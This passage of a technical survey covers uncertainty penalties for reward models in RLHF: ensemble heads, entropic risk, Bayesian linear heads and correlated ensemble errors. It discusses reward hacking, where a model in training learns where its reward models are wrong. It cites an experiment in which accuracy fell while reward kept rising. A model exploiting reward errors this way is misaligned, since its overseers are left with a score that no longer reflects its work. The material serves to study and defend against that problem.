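2. It multiplies each weight by exp(−r/β₂), where r is that head's score and β₂ = 0.05, and rescales. This favours the lower scores.

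The final reward is the weighted average. If two heads have equal weights and scores of 0.9 and 0.7, the second step lowers the average from 0.80 to 0.704. If the scores are 0.81 and 0.79, the average falls only to 0.798. The second step therefore acts as an uncertainty penalty, which is about σ²/β₂ when the heads nearly agree.

Qiao and colleagues give two reasons for needing it. The reward model makes mistakes on unfamiliar problems, and its training labels often come from a stronger solver than the one it later guides, so the reward model overestimates the weaker solver's chances. They tested the system on four sets of problems with images. An eight-billion-parameter model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model chose one.

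| Way of choosing | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Single solution, no choice | 51.8 |
| Majority vote | 54.3 |
| Ordinary process reward model | 55.0 |
| Plain average of the heads | 55.3 |
| BayesianPRM without step 2 | 55.7 |
| BayesianPRM without step 1 | 55.9 |
| BayesianPRM | 56.5 |

The penalty in step 2 adds about 0.8 points, a modest gain given that results on a single problem set varied by 0.5 to 1.1 points between training runs. It improved the scores themselves more, reducing the average gap between predicted and actual success rates from 25.7 to 18.6 percentage points. The gap fell further, to 12.6 points, when the held-out success rates came from the solver that the model was going to guide.

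The correction only lowers reward estimates, so it can't help where the model underestimates. The best penalty strength also varied, and was lower for one of the four problem sets. Choosing among 16 solutions is a milder test than training, where many thousands of updates give a language model more chances to find errors.

### Choosing the size of the penalty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the penalty from an imaginary adversary. Developers usually add a term to the training objective that keeps the language model close to its original version, with a coefficient β. The adversary may replace the reward posterior p for an answer by any distribution Q, but has to pay β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from p. The worst it can do gives an effective reward of

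−β ln E[exp(−r/β)]

which is the entropic risk from earlier with θ = 1/β, applied to one answer at a time. If the posterior is normal with mean μ, this equals μ − σ²/(2β).

Three common rules are special cases of the effective reward. It approaches the ensemble's mean as β grows, and the lowest score of any member as β shrinks to zero. The rule in between, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, is exact for a normal posterior. For example, if eight of ten reward models give an answer 5 and the other two give it 0, the mean and the variance are both 4.

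| β | Exact effective reward | μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.78 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | −4.00 |

At β = 0.25 the variance rule gives a reward below every member's score, because the ensemble is far from normal.

For a normal posterior, the same derivation with the signs reversed gives an effective reward of μ + σ²/(2β). Hahami and colleagues call this the Bayesian choice when robustness is no concern. It follows from their assumption that an answer is "optimal" with probability proportional to exp(r/β). An agent that maximises expected reward would use μ instead. The added term isn't an argument for exploration, since nobody learns anything from the answer.

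The variance rule penalizes small disagreements much less than subtracting kσ with k = 2 would. It subtracts at least 2σ only if σ is at least 4β. With β = 1 and σ = 0.2, it subtracts 0.02, which is a tenth of σ. The pessimist's bound with k = 2 therefore doesn't apply to it.

σ can come from a Bayesian linear head instead of an ensemble. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes one that computes the reward as θ·z, where z is a list of features from the language model. It puts a normal prior on the weights θ and approximates their posterior with a normal distribution whose covariance is H⁻¹. The variance of an answer's reward is zᵀH⁻¹z. H starts at the prior's precision and grows with each human comparison. With a single feature, each comparison adds p(1 − p) times the squared difference in that feature, where p is the probability that the first answer wins. For example, suppose the precision starts at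 1, and people compare 100 pairs of answers that differ by 1 in the feature and are equally likely to win. H rises to 26, so σ for that weight falls from 1 to 0.2. If a feature never differed between the compared answers, its weight keeps a σ of 1, and an answer that exploits the feature gets a large penalty.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a language model trained on the posterior mean of the reward receives its ordinary update. Any change to the update can therefore only come from the posterior's spread.

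### What the spread has to cover

The pessimist's bound assumes that R̂ underestimates the true reward by at most kσ along the optimal policy's path and overestimates it by at most kσ along the path of the policy the agent chooses. The second condition is harder to meet because the agent chooses its policy for its high estimates. A σ that is right on average over the training data may be much too small for the answers the search selects.

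The assumption also has to hold for all relevant answers at once. With a perfectly calibrated normal posterior, one answer lies within 2σ of its estimate about 95% of the time, but the probability that sixteen independent answers all lie within 2σ of their estimates is 47%. For a thousand independent answers, k has to be about 4 to raise that probability to 95%. Qiao and colleagues report calibration measures for the predicted success rate but not for the spread around it, so their measures don't test this assumption.

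Suppose σ is too small, so that the errors can reach ckσ for some c above 1. Repeating the derivation gives a loss of at most

(c + 1)kU(π\*) + (c − 1)kU(π⁻)

The bound again includes the uncertainty along the agent's own path, which pessimism was meant to remove. If σ is half as large as it should be, c is 2 and the bound is 3kU(π\*) + kU(π⁻). A small ensemble can easily produce such errors. According to Hahami and colleagues, an estimate of σ² from five members has a typical relative error of 71%, and the same formula gives 32% for twenty members.

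*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* derives its penalty in a way that makes the assumption explicit. The 2025 paper takes rewards to be linear in the features h of an answer, and summarises the features of ordinary answers in a matrix Σ. If the weights are off by Δ, and ΔᵀΣΔ (roughly the average squared error on ordinary answers) is at most B, then the error on any answer is at most

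√B × √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h)

This bound has the form kσ, with k = √B. With a single feature of typical size 1 and B = 0.04, the error is at most 0.2 on a typical answer and at most 2 when the feature is ten times as large. The inequality holds for every answer, however hard the language model searches. But it requires the true reward to be linear in those features. If people care about something the features don't measure, the spread won't reflect the resulting error.

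Shaping can also distort σ. Suppose γ = 1 and consider the two candidate rewards on which the stepwise minimum failed, which differ only in that one includes a potential of 5 at state B. If they are equally likely, entering B has a mean reward of 2.5 and leaving has a mean of −2.5, each with σ = 2.5. The means cancel, but a penalty of 2σ per step subtracts 10 from the visit, even though its total reward is certain. The designer can avoid this by removing the potentials first, or by computing σ for the return of each whole route instead of for each step.

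### Errors that every member shares

Members of an ensemble usually learn from similar data and may make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this does to averages and to disagreement. If J reward models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

If each reward model's error has variance σ² and the errors have pairwise correlation ρ = 0.5, averaging twenty models reduces the variance about as much as averaging 1.9 independent ones, and adding more models can't bring it below σ²/2. The expected disagreement among J models, measured as the variance of their predictions, is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. As ρ rises, the average becomes less reliable but the predictions differ less, so a penalty based on disagreement gets smaller when it should get larger.

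The scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every model scores an answer at 8, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 3 with every model wrong by 5. In the pessimist's bound, an error of up to δ per step that the spread doesn't cover adds at most 2δ/(1 − γ) to the loss. A shared error is harmless if the models overrate every answer to a question by the same amount, because the ranking of the answers doesn't change, just as subtracting Φ(s₀) doesn't change the ranking of policies.

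Afrin and Shihab also bound the loss from choosing the highest-scoring of K answers. If v is the variance of the average error and the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected loss in quality is at most

2√(2v ln K)

For twenty reward models with σ = 1 and K = 16 answers, the bound is 1.05 if the models' errors are independent and 3.4 if their correlation is ρ = 0.5. With the same correlation and a thousand answers, it is 5.4. The bound also holds for a search that uses earlier scores to choose what to try next, but only if the errors are still as small on average and as light-tailed given everything the search has already found. A language model in training could break this condition by learning where the reward models are wrong.

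This appears to have happened in an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), which trained a model on mathematics problems with a reward based on how confidently four language models judged its solution to be correct. One of the four was the model in training, and the other three were fixed models from different developers. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the average reward kept rising. The method averaged the four judgments and had no penalty for disagreement. Such a penalty would have helped only if the judges disagreed about the bad solutions.

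Detecting an error that all members of the ensemble share requires outside evidence. A stronger model can provide some, but Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in its judgments cannot be distinguished from a shared error. Two outside judges with independent errors, such as a program that checks answers and a separate model, solve this problem. The covariance between errors measured against the first judge and errors measured against the second excludes both judges' noise.

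When people can supply more comparisons, uncertainty becomes a reason to check an answer more closely. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses the spread of a Bayesian reward model to decide which answers people should compare next. This applies the optimist's rule to questions instead of actions. Like the penalty, it misses answers that every plausible reward model overrates, because those answers look certain and are never selected for comparison. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. Random selection has some chance of including an answer on which all the models are wrong.
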